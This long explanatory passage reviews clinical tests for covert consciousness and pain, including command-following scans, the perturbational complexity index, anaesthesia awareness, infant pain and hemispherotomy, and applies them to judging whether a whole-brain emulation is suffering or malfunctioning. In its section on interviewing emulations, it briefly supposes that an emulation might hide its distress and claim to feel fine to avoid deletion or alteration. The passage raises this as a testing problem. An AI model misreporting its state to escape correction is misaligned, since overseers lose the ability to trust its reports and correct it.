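Researchers have since tried to use such responses for communication. In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* reported that unresponsive patients in intensive care had controlled a computer tone through a standard EEG. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) used another portable method, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. It found brain activity in response to commands in eight of 23 unresponsive patients.

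### Why many people who can follow commands still fail

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of covert command-following. It combined fMRI and EEG results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. These patients were typically younger than the others, and a larger share had injuries from accidents or violence rather than from causes such as stroke or cardiac arrest.

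The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands, or in some cases speak. The same brain tests detected a response in only 43 of them (38%), missing most of the people known to understand. One likely reason is that the tasks are tiring. A patient may have to imagine an action for 15 to 30 seconds, stop, and repeat this six to eight times. Nicholas Schiff, who led the study, said in Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious* that he had tried the task in a scanner and found it hard. Even in healthy volunteers, the centres' methods had detected responses in 70 to 100% of people.

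If the tests miss so many people, the true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands may be well above 25%. Let *s* be the chance that the tests detect someone who can follow commands, *f* the chance of a false alarm in someone who can't, and *p* the share of unresponsive patients who test positive. The share who can really follow commands is then

$$x = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

With *p* at 25% and *s* at 38%, the answer depends heavily on the false alarms:

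| False-alarm rate | Unresponsive patients who can really follow commands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 27% |

These are only illustrations. The formula assumes that the tests work equally well in both groups, but the unresponsive patients may have had worse injuries. The patients were also not a representative sample, and the share with covert responses ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

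Bodien and colleagues designed their analyses to keep false alarms rare, but in patients who had both fMRI and EEG, the two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. This could be because patients drift in and out of awareness or because the methods measure different abilities, but false alarms might also contribute.

*False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (2026) explains how false alarms can arise. EEG recordings made close together tend to resemble one another whatever the patient is doing, so an analysis that treats them as independent can exaggerate the evidence for a response. This happened with one widely cited result. One way to check is to run the same analysis on recordings made when nobody gave a command, where any "response" must be false. The paper also notes that European and US guidelines recommend these brain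 tests only weakly.

### Measuring complexity without the patient's help

Some brain tests only require the patient to hear. *Can she hear me?* (2026) cites 2005 scans in which minimally conscious patients' brains responded to speech much as healthy people's did. Such a response is weaker evidence of awareness than following a command, because the brain can process some speech during sleep.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) doesn't even depend on hearing. Marcello Massimini's group in Milan introduced it in 2013, with Adenauer Casali as first author. They reasoned that a conscious brain has many parts that influence one another but behave differently, so a disturbance in one place should cause a widespread and varied response. The measurement has five steps:

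1. A coil held against the head gives a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The operator repeats it, usually a few hundred times.
2. At least 60 electrodes on the scalp record the response. A computer averages the recordings and estimates how active each part of the cortex was at each moment, for about a third of a second after the pulse.
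3. The computer makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where activity differs significantly from the activity before the pulse, and 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct pieces it needs to rebuild the table.
5. The computer divides this count by the number of pieces it would expect for a random table of the same size with the same share of 1s.

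In symbols,

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *c* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of entries in the table and *p* the share of them that are 1. The result is close to 0 for a very simple response and close to 1 for one as irregular as random numbers.

The compression algorithm copies the longest stretch that has already appeared, adds one new digit, and counts the result as one piece. For example, the sequence 1111110000000000 splits into three pieces (1, 111110 and 000000000). The sequence 0001101001000101 also has six 1s and ten 0s, but it splits into six pieces (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101).

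A response can be simple because it stays in one place. *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* explains that activity after a pulse spreads to other regions in people who are awake, but stays near the stimulated spot in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. A response can also be simple because every region does the same thing at once, which makes the rows of the table repeat one another. Only a response that is both widespread and varied scores highly.

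In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold for consciousness using 150 people who could say what they had experienced. Some were awake, and others had just woken from sleep or anaesthesia. An index score of 0.31 perfectly separated those who reported experiences from those who reported none. People who had been unresponsive on ketamine but remembered dreams scored above it, which suggests that the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness. The researchers chose the threshold to fit these same people, so the perfect separation somewhat overstates the test's accuracy. The comparison also relies on memory, since someone who reported nothing might have forgotten an experience.

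Results from brain-injured patients are a fairer test. The second study in this table, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the threshold on a separately collected group:

| Patients scoring above the threshold | Casarotto and colleagues | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 (95%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Vegetative | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

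The index therefore misses far fewer conscious patients than the command tests do. A score above the threshold is harder to interpret in a vegetative patient. The patient may be covertly aware, or the cortex may be able to produce complex activity without any experience, and clinicians have no independent way to check which.

The equipment also limits who can have the test. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), the standard version is hard to use outside academic centres, but a faster version needs fewer electrodes and is almost as sensitive. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and Cambareri, 2026) describes an intensive care patient who appeared vegetative on other tests, including advanced ones, but whose response to TMS suggested consciousness.

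The score does not measure what the experience is like, so someone in severe pain and someone having a pleasant dream could both score well above 0.31.

### Awareness under anaesthesia

Surgical patients often can't show distress because anaesthetists give them a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them but doesn't make them unconscious. In the 1970s the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall found a way to check whether the anaesthetic had made them unconscious, called the isolated forearm technique. *General Anesthesia* explains that before giving the relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm so that the drug can't reach the hand. During the operation, the anaesthetist can then ask the patient to squeeze with that hand.

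Estimates of how many patients are aware depend mainly on whether researchers ask during the operation or afterwards:

| Method | Share of patients aware |
|---|---|
| Isolated forearm, at any point (22 studies, 1,131 patients) | 34.8% |
| Isolated forearm, just after doctors inserted a breathing tube | about 5% |
| Interviews after surgery (300 patients) | 0.3%, or one patient |
| Search of several hospital sources (21,099 patients) | 0.0095%, or two patients |

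The first figure comes from a meta-analysis cited in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*. The interviews are from Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, and the hospital search is from *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness*. The isolated forearm studies used different drugs and doses, so 34.8% is not the rate in an ordinary operation. But even 5% is more than ten times the rate found by interviews, mainly because anaesthetics disrupt memory, so patients who answered a command usually don't remember doing so.

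The 5% figure comes from a 2017 study by Robert Sanders and colleagues, in which 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand on request. When the anaesthetist asked them to squeeze again if they were in pain, five of the 12 did.

It is less clear how much distress such patients feel. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that they answer commands but don't move the free hand on their own to attract attention, as a frightened person presumably would. They may be calm, or they may be able to respond but unable to start an action, like the man with a damaged striatum who spoke only when prompted. EEG monitoring doesn't resolve this question either. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* notes that a few patients obey commands even when their forehead EEG looks like that of adequate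 anaesthesia.

### Judging pain from behaviour

When patients can't report pain, clinicians usually score how they react to something that should hurt. In 2012, Camille Chatelle and colleagues published the revised Nociception Coma Scale for people with disorders of consciousness. An examiner presses hard on a fingernail and gives 0 to 3 points each for movement, sounds and facial expression. A total of 4 or more out of 9 indicated a painful stimulus with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 97%, so about a quarter of painful presses scored below 4, but harmless touches rarely scored 4 or more.

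These figures show that the scale can detect a reaction to a painful stimulus, but a reaction doesn't show that the patient felt pain, because the spinal cord and brainstem can produce withdrawal and grimacing as reflexes. The scale also can't detect pain in someone who is completely paralysed.

The Premature Infant Pain Profile scores facial expressions, heart rate and blood oxygen, then adds points if the baby is very premature or was asleep, because such babies react less to the same procedure. *Pain in infants* describes a study of 13 premature babies who were given the opioid fentanyl as a nasal spray on 22 occasions around painful procedures. Their average score fell from 5.4 to 4.2 out of 21. The fall was small, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of it the drug caused.

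### Does pain have a signature in the brain?

A brain scan might detect pain that a patient cannot express. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used fMRI to find a pattern of brain activity they called the neurologic pain signature. They applied heat to healthy volunteers' arms and trained a computer to predict from the scans how much it hurt. The pattern assigns a positive or negative weight to each small volume of the brain, and the score is the weighted sum of the activity. The score distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in new volunteers with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 93%, and it fell when volunteers received an opioid.

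Other researchers doubt that such activity is specific to pain. In 2011 André Mouraux and colleagues found that harmless touches, sounds and flashes of light activated most of the same regions as painful stimuli when they grabbed attention equally. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. Pressing a sharp object against their skin activated these regions about as much as in healthy people.

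These results are strong evidence against inferring pain from which regions are active, but weaker evidence against Wager's signature, which depends on the detailed pattern within those regions. In a 2016 study by Anjali Krishnan and colleagues, the signature responded to volunteers' own pain but not to pictures of other people being hurt. But its developers trained it on healthy adults who could rate their pain. In a patient with a damaged brain, the pattern might change or disappear while the pain remained. And as pain asymbolia shows, people may feel pain without much distress, so a signature for one might not detect the other.

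The same doubts apply to babies. In 2015 Sezgi Goksan and colleagues gently poked the feet of ten newborns and ten adults with a blunt probe that adults found mildly painful. Of the 20 brain regions active in the adults, 18 were also active in the babies. The overlap makes it more likely that newborns feel something similar, but can't prove it.

### Surgery on infants with little anaesthesia

Doctors once withheld anaesthesia from newborns because there was no proof that they felt pain. Many believed that newborns' nervous systems were too immature for it. *Fetal Pain* (2026) adds that clinicians worried about the dangers of opioids, and *Frontiers in Pain Research* mentions a belief that anaesthetics would poison babies' hearts. These worries had some basis, since newborns are fragile and opioids can stop them breathing.

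Surgeons commonly operated on babies who had been given a muscle relaxant and only a weak anaesthetic or none. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s on babies who had surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. Of these babies, 77% received only a muscle relaxant or a relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. One premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, had this operation in 1985 with a relaxant and no anaesthetic, and died some weeks later. His mother's campaign brought the practice to public attention.

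Evidence from Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues changed this. In a trial published in 1987, they operated on 16 premature babies under nitrous oxide and randomly chose which would also receive fentanyl. Those without fentanyl had higher levels of stress hormones for up to a day after surgery, needed more help with breathing, and had more complications. In a second trial, with 36 newborns, adding the anaesthetic halothane also reduced the hormonal response.

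In 1992 Anand and Paul Hickey reported a trial of deeper anaesthesia in 45 newborns having heart surgery. None of the 30 given high doses of the opioid sufentanil died, compared with four of the 15 given halothane and morphine.

These trials showed that withholding anaesthesia did harm, which removed the main argument for withholding it. They did not prove that newborns feel pain, because the body can release stress hormones during surgery even when a person is unconscious. Later work suggested that early pain can have lasting effects. In 1997 Anna Taddio and colleagues found that boys circumcised without an anaesthetic cream reacted more strongly to vaccinations four to six months later than boys who had received it.

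Doctors had seen babies cry and struggle but dismissed the behaviour as reflex. They also weighed the visible risk that the drugs might kill the baby against suffering that nobody could measure, and this seems to have mattered at least as much as any finding about the newborn brain.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Cortex that has lost all its connections produces no behaviour for clinicians to interpret. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The patient can still talk about what the other hemisphere experiences, but the isolated cortex can neither sense the world nor move the body.

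Bayne and colleagues call any such system an island of awareness if it is conscious. They suggest that other islands might exist in brains kept alive outside the body, or in organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. An emulation running without a body would also be one if it had experiences.

Scans of blood flow at first suggested that isolated cortex might be conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two young patients and found that the isolated hemisphere still had organised networks. A classifier trained on data from other patients matched its activity most closely to the minimally conscious state.

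*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 people studied after the operation. The researchers looked for the default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. In eight patients, the isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, and activity in its parts of the network still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people. However, activity elsewhere did not fall as it normally does when the network becomes active. Bauer and colleagues infer that any consciousness in the isolated hemisphere would probably be reduced.

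Electrical recordings point towards unconsciousness. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined EEGs from ten awake children before the operation and at least six months after it. They measured how quickly the power of the brain's electrical activity falls as frequency rises:

$$\text{power} \propto f^{\,\beta}$$

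Here *f* is the frequency and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if β is −3, it cuts the power to an eighth. The exponent becomes more negative when slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

After surgery, β fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children, to a level between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep in 44 healthy children. The connected hemisphere still looked awake, even though it had also lost its links to the other side, so the slow waves in the isolated cortex probably come from losing input from deeper structures such as the thalamus and brainstem. This fits the rat cortex model described earlier, in which neuromodulators suppressed slow waves.

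The state isn't ordinary sleep. The waves were smaller and longer than in sleeping children, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates. The waves were also still present in recordings made up to three years after surgery.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They cite a survey in which people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time, so even if the cortex's activity matched deep sleep perfectly, it might still be aware. Slow waves also occur in some people who are clearly conscious, such as those with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition that affects development.

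The evidence from slow waves seems stronger than the evidence from the default-mode network. Bauer and colleagues treat activity in that network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that this activity can persist in deep sleep and general anaesthesia, and that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it in people who are having vivid experiences. If so, it may not be necessary either. Anil Seth, who worked on the EEG study, told Scientific American that absent or diminished consciousness was the most sensible interpretation (*Can a severed brain remain conscious?*).

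Both groups suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with TMS and measuring the complexity of its response. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object to relying on such measures, because researchers validated them on people and animals that could give ordinary signs of consciousness. An isolated hemisphere can't report afterwards whether it was dreaming, as people waking from ketamine can, so nothing would confirm a high score.

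## How could testers tell a suffering emulation from a malfunctioning one?

Testers would have to check separately for faults and for distress, because an emulation could have either, both or neither. A construction error could cause suffering, much as a seizure in the amygdala can cause terror, so finding a fault doesn't rule out suffering. An emulation with no construction errors could also suffer, for example because the original person was depressed or because it missed its family.

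People can also feel distress without showing it, and show it without feeling it:

| | Distress is felt | Distress is not felt |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of distress | distress that shows, as in someone who says they are frightened and tries to get away | malfunction that looks like distress, as in pathological crying |
| No signs of distress | hidden distress, as in some motionless people with catatonia | no distress, though there may be other faults |

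Better instruments can reveal distress that an interview would miss. But no instrument shows directly whether an emulation is suffering or only malfunctioning, so testers would have to infer it.

### Measuring the network

Linssen and Koene propose testing both the emulated network and the emulated person. The network tests measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how correlated or synchronised their activity is, whether particular spike patterns recur, and how complex the response to a stimulus is. No single measure captures the behaviour of such a large network, so they recommend combining many.

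Engineers could record every neuron in an emulation, whereas electrodes in a living brain sample very few. Engineers could also rerun the same stretch of activity with smaller time steps or higher numerical precision. Network statistics should therefore be a good way to detect numerical errors and runaway activity.

However, testers would not know what most of the values should be. Nobody has recorded every neuron in a human brain, so the normal ranges come from small samples, often in animals. Testers could instead calculate what scalp electrodes would pick up from the emulation and compare that with the original person's EEG. But scalp electrodes barely detect activity in deep structures such as the amygdala, so the emulation could match that EEG and still have a fault there.

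With so much data, testers would also find meaningless differences. If they checked 200 independent statistics and called the most extreme 5% of normal values abnormal, a healthy emulation would have about ten abnormal results.

Even if testers detected a real abnormality, they might learn little about whether the emulation was suffering. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers cannot yet interpret spiking activity in general. Testers might find that a group of neurons fired too much without knowing whether the result was fear, a false memory or no experience at all.

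### Testing abilities

The tests of the person come mostly from psychology and neurology:

| Ability | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | N-back | say whether each item matches the one *N* steps earlier |
| Visual memory | Benton Visual Retention Test | remember an abstract figure |
| Flexibility | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | change strategy when the feedback changes |
| Attention | Stroop test | name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green |
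| Several abilities at once | Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test | add up spoken numbers at a set pace |

Linssen and Koene also suggest mazes, peg boards, retelling stories, and questions about the person's memories and profession. The emulation should match the original person's scores, not beat them. If the original person had dyslexia, an emulation that read fluently would be an inaccurate copy.

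Engineers could give an emulation the same test many times from one saved state, so that it never remembered an earlier attempt. Psychologists can't do this with people, who improve with practice. The spread of the scores would show how much they vary by chance.

Psychologists developed these tests for people with ordinary bodies, so an emulation might do badly on a peg board because its simulated fingers were clumsy. Testers could check by comparing its results on several tests of the same ability. If the emulation also typed slowly but solved mazes normally when it could answer aloud, the hands would be the likely problem.

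Ability tests are much better at finding malfunction than suffering. Pain, depression or a weakened connection could each lower someone's score on a memory test, and many people do skilled work while depressed or in pain. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Showing that an emulation was not suffering would take still more evidence.

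### Asking the emulation

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) explains that researchers prefer subjective reports for assessing conscious perception in humans because they usually treat them as a direct view of a person's experience. But some brain damage makes sincere reports wrong, as in anosognosia. Linssen and Koene note that people sometimes exaggerate on tests, try to look better or worse than they are, or answer carelessly. A suffering emulation might say it felt fine if it expected engineers to delete it or alter its mind after a complaint.

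Testers could start several copies from one saved state and ask each the same question, changing only the wording or the interviewer. No copy's answer could influence another's. If the copies rated their distress anywhere from 2 to 9 out of 10, testers could not rely on any single rating.

Testers could also try to decode the emulation's thoughts from its neural activity, which Linssen and Koene expect to be comparatively easy with access to the whole brain. Decoding might reveal a deliberate lie. But researchers train decoders by matching brain activity to what people perceive, do or report, so a decoder for feelings would still depend on self-report.

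The same is true of nearly every other measure. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, argue that all empirical tests of consciousness ultimately depend on behavioural reports. Researchers validate a brain measure by checking that it agrees with what people say they experienced.

### Computing clinical markers from the full state

Doctors use brain markers when patients can't report anything, and engineers could calculate similar markers for an emulation. To calculate the perturbational complexity index, they could stimulate any group of neurons and record all the others directly, instead of working through the skull.

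But the threshold of 0.31 comes from scalp recordings of living people. An index calculated from individual neurons would be a different measure, and nobody knows what threshold it should have. Engineers could keep the old threshold by simulating the skull and electrodes and calculating the index from the simulated recordings, but they would lose most of the benefit of having access to every neuron.

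Complete access could even produce a falsely high score. Engineers might run the emulation twice from the same state, once with the pulse and once without, and record every difference. But in the rat cortex model, a single extra spike soon changed the whole course of the activity, so the two runs could differ in a complex way simply because the network was chaotic. To avoid this, engineers would have to average over many starting states, as clinicians average over many pulses.

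Pain signatures based on fMRI would also be hard to apply to an emulation, because fMRI measures blood flow and the emulation may not include blood vessels. Engineers would then have to calculate the blood flow that its neural activity would have caused. An error in that calculation could change the pain score without any change in the emulated brain.

Bodily signs such as grimacing, sweating or a racing heart would depend on the simulated body. A steady heartbeat might mean that the emulation was calm, or that its fear circuits were not connected to the simulated heart.

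A marker can also be stronger evidence of consciousness in one group than in another. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of following commands, which is strong evidence of consciousness in a patient but not in some AI systems. An emulation is more like a patient than most software, because it follows commands by the same kind of internal process as a patient does. A construction error weakens this comparison, especially if the error is in the circuits that the marker measures.

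### Comparing the emulation with the original person

Records made before the scan would help with all these tests. If a person scored 130 on a reasoning test with an average of 100, and their emulation scored 105, the emulation would be slightly above average but 25 points below the original.

One earlier score isn't enough, because people have good and bad days. If the original took a test *n* times, testers could judge the emulation's score *x* with

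$$t = \frac{x - \bar{b}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the original's average score and *s* is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose that the average was 50, the standard deviation was 5 and the emulation scored 38:

| Sessions before the scan | *t* | Chance of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.08 | about 1 in 6 |
| 10 | −2.29 | just under 1 in 20 |

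A 12-point drop is weak evidence after three sessions and moderate evidence after ten. The calculation assumes the sessions are independent and the scores follow a bell curve.

The person could also help researchers learn what distress looks like in their own brain. They might rate mild heat on the arm or watch a sad film while researchers recorded their brain activity. Testers could then look for the same patterns in the emulation, instead of relying on an average from other people. These records would cover only mild distress, since researchers could not ethically terrify someone.

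Some changes in an emulation's behavior would come from its situation and not from errors. Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs, goals and personality to change after they leave their biological body. They suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, under controlled conditions, before the person has time to change. That makes sense for finding faults present at the start, but problems caused by learning or homeostatic plasticity might take days to appear. Testers would need to repeat the battery, and would then find it harder to tell a slowly developing fault from an understandable reaction to being uploaded.

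A baseline shows whether the emulation has changed, but not whether it is well. The usual plan is to scan a brain after death, so the first people scanned may have been terminally ill. If someone rated their pain at 6 out of 10 throughout their last month, their emulation might also rate its pain at 6. It would match the baseline and might still be in considerable pain.

### What a test result would mean

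Sensitivity is the share of distressed runs that a test detects, and specificity is the share of other runs that it correctly clears. Suppose for now that emulations can feel, that 10% of runs contain distress, and that a test has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are invented. The last column uses a sensitivity of 38%. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, brain tests for command-following detected that share of visibly responsive patients.

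| Out of 1,000 runs | 75% sensitivity | 38% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, test positive | 75 | 38 |
| Distressed, test negative | 25 | 62 |
| Not distressed, test positive | 90 | 90 |
| Not distressed, test negative | 810 | 810 |
| Chance of distress after a positive result | 75/165 = 45% | 38/128 = 30% |
| Chance of distress after a negative result | 25/835 = 3% | 62/872 = 7% |

Most positive results would be false even on the better test, because far more runs would be without distress than with it. A positive result on that test would still matter, since it would raise the chance of distress from 10% to 45%. A negative result on the weaker test would lower the chance only from 10% to 7%.

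What testers can conclude from a result also depends on how common distress is. If half of the earliest runs involved distress, the chance of distress would be 88% after a positive result on the better test and still 22% after a negative one.

A second test could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Starting from the original 10%, and with both tests as good as the better one, two positive results would mean an 86% chance of distress, and two negative results would mean a chance of less than 1%. But the second test would add almost nothing if the same fault caused errors in both. For example, an interview and a written questionnaire could both miss the distress of an emulation with damaged language areas.

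When two tests disagree, Bayne and colleagues recommend first checking whether each suits the subject. If an emulation had a complex response to a pulse but ignored spoken commands, testers should check whether it could hear. If both tests were suitable, testers would have to judge which was more likely to be wrong, based on how the tests perform in similar groups.

### Why nobody can measure the sensitivity

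To measure the sensitivity of a distress test, researchers would need emulations they already knew were distressed. Bayne and colleagues point out the same problem for tests of consciousness in general. We have no independent way to tell who is conscious, and if we did, we wouldn't need the tests. Researchers partly avoid the problem in humans by starting with people whose reports they trust, but an emulation's reports are among the things that need testing.

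If the sensitivity in the example were completely unknown, the chance of distress after a negative result could be anywhere from 0 to 11%. At a sensitivity of 10%, the result would be uninformative because the test would come up positive equally often with and without distress.

To measure how well a test detects faults, engineers could weaken inhibition by 5% in 100 runs and count how many the test flagged. But they wouldn't know how many of those runs contained distress, so they would learn how sensitive the test is to malfunction, not to suffering. They would also have inflicted any distress the fault caused.

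Bayne and colleagues discuss several ways to justify a test without a known group. Researchers can argue that it is a version of an accepted test, as they did when they began looking for responses to commands in brain activity instead of visible behavior. That argument doesn't justify extending the test to a new kind of subject. Researchers can also derive a test from a theory of consciousness, but scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and most describe healthy adult humans. Checking a theory also requires some way to tell who is conscious, so the reasoning can become circular.

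They favour starting with people who can report their experiences, keeping the tests that agree with one another, and then extending these tests to similar groups while revising both the tests and the theory. They compare this method with the history of the thermometer. People first relied on their own sense of hot and cold, then built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct their senses.

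It is unclear how soon this process could reach emulations, because that depends on what counts as similar. A good emulation of an adult would be organised more like the people who can report their experiences than a newborn baby is, but its physical material would be less like theirs than an octopus's is. Choosing between these measures requires a view on whether the material matters for consciousness.

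### States that no patient has been in

A test that works on patients could also fail because the emulation is in a condition no human has experienced. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of people. Many of her parameters start as averages across those people, and her mental processes are barely coherent at first. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, they resemble those of someone dreaming or psychotic. Her thinking becomes coherent after another million years or so of trial and error.

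The company could watch for brain states that correspond to pain in humans and keep Emma out of them. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would reliably protect her, because for much of her training her states would be far outside the normal human range. They also raise the possibility of "alien harms", which humans can neither undergo nor imagine. Just as a bat may have sensations that we lack, an unusual mind might suffer in ways that we can't.

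They also argue that the company would have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, but not suffering itself. Suppose engineers adjusted Emma's parameters until she stopped complaining. Some adjustments might relieve her distress, while others might only stop her from expressing it. If engineers tried adjustments at random, and five of the possible ones relieved her distress while 15 merely silenced her, an adjustment that stopped the complaints would be three times as likely to have merely silenced her as to have relieved her distress. The same problem would arise if engineers targeted a brain marker instead of her complaints.

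Bradley and Saad say that Emma's story is not a prediction of how a typical emulation would be treated. An emulation of one person would probably start much closer to a normal human state and have a baseline, which Emma lacks. But engineers might still have to correct its early versions by trial and error. Those versions would be the hardest to test because they would differ most from the patients on whom doctors validated the markers.

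Even engineers who sincerely wanted to prevent suffering could make the same mistake if they trusted the measure they were trying to improve. They could reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of the tuning and using them only to check the result. If the complaints disappeared but the other signs of distress remained, the engineers would have reason to think they had only silenced the emulation.

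### Can an emulation feel anything?

All these tests compare an emulation with humans who have feelings. If software can't feel, every sign of distress in an ordinary digital emulation is a malfunction or an accurate imitation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, lists reasons to believe and to doubt that digital minds are possible. One reason to believe it is that the brain seems special because of how it works, not what it is made of. One reason to doubt it is that experience might require biological material, or something that no current theory describes.

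**Functionalist views.** On these views, an emulation can feel if it has the right organisation. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to define what it would have to share with a brain. In their earlier work, two internal states *x* and *y* counted as the same if they would always lead to the same outputs:

$$x \sim y \quad \text{if} \quad b_x(w) = b_y(w) \ \text{for every input sequence } w$$

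Here $b_x(w)$ is the output of a system that starts in state *x* and receives the inputs *w*. By this definition, a system with normal internal processing is equivalent to a giant table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs. Kanai and Ma now consider this definition inadequate for consciousness, and their new one also compares what happens inside the two systems when someone disturbs their internal parts.

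They conclude that if consciousness depends on this internal organisation, any system that physically has the same organisation has the same conscious properties, even if we call it a simulation. They don't claim that every brain simulation is conscious, or that consciousness depends on organisation.

Comparing the internal responses of the brain and the emulation is more important for testers than conversation. They would disturb the same part of each and check whether the effects matched. They could never test every pair of neurons, since a human brain has about 3.7 × 10²¹ of them. As with Chalmers's argument, a construction error would also remove the guarantee that the emulation has the same experiences as the brain, but it would not show that those experiences had disappeared.

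**Integrated information theory** leads to almost the opposite advice. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of small systems made of on-off units, where one system was a basic computer that simulated the other perfectly. According to the theory, the two did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. The researchers infer, as Tononi and Koch did, that the same could be true of a computer simulating a brain.

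Integrated information theory helped inspire the perturbational complexity index, as Bayne and colleagues note. But according to the theory, a high score calculated from simulated neurons would not show that the computer was conscious. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. Testers who accepted the theory would have to study how the physical parts of the chips affect one another, and could ignore what the emulation said about its feelings.

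In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth argues that simulating the brain's mechanisms would guarantee consciousness only if computation is enough to produce it. He suspects that feeling depends on being alive, because living cells constantly rebuild themselves and the brain's predictions help keep the body alive. A computer doesn't have to maintain itself this way.

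Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of the biological view. In one, a machine could process information exactly as the brain does and still lack consciousness because of what it is made of. They argue that no experiment could support this version, because the machine and the brain would give identical results. They mention a blind patient who reported simple visual sensations when researchers stimulated the patient's brain through implanted electrodes. The researchers relied on this report, but anyone who holds this version could always doubt it because the implant was not biological.

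That is a good reason not to expect a test, but it doesn't make the view false, as Klatzmann and Doerig accept. Functionalists have the same difficulty, since they can't use identical behaviour to prove that a machine is conscious.

In the other version, biology matters because it allows processing that machines can't reproduce. This is testable if its supporters say which feature matters and what should happen without it. One candidate is the continuous variation of voltages in neurons, which a digital computer can only approximate. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that digital models capture the important features of chaotic weather despite rounding, so supporters would have to show that consciousness is different. If the supporters were right about some feature, an emulation might have a defect that no change to its parameters could fix, and testers could look for such a defect.

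The hardware could matter on some of these views. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a duplicate of a brain must share its relevant physical properties and causal processes, while a simulation only has to share its mathematical structure. By that standard, some analogue chips might duplicate simple neural structures that an ordinary computer only simulates. Testers might have to reconsider their conclusions if engineers moved an emulation from one kind of machine to another, although this doesn't show that such chips could feel.

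| View | Could a digital emulation suffer? | What testers should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | yes, with the right organisation | how its internal parts respond to disturbances |
| Integrated information theory | probably not on an ordinary computer | the physical circuits of the machine |
| Biological, material matters in itself | no | nothing that it does could settle the question |
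| Biological, material allows special processing | not if it lacks that processing | whether the proposed feature is present and affects consciousness |

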